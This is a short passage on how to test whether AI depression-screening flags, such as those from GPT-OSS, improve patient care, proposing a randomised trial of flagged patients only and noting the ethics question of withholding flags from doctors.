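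The four AI studies of volunteers, insurance calls, psychiatric patients and clinic visits compared flags with a label but did not follow patients to find out whether a flag changed their care or health. To test this, researchers following Thombs and colleagues' criteria would leave out patients with known depression, randomly assign the rest before any screening, and give both groups the same access to treatment.

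Software allows a more efficient trial design. It can score every visit without alerting the doctor, so researchers could randomise only the flagged patients and show the doctor the flag for half of them. Unflagged patients get the same care either way, so leaving them out increases the average difference between the groups. At the rates for GPT-OSS, which would flag about 400 of every 1,000 patients, that difference would be about 2.5 times as large as in a trial of everyone. But some doctors would not be told that the software had flagged their patient as possibly depressed, and an ethics committee would have to decide whether that is acceptable.
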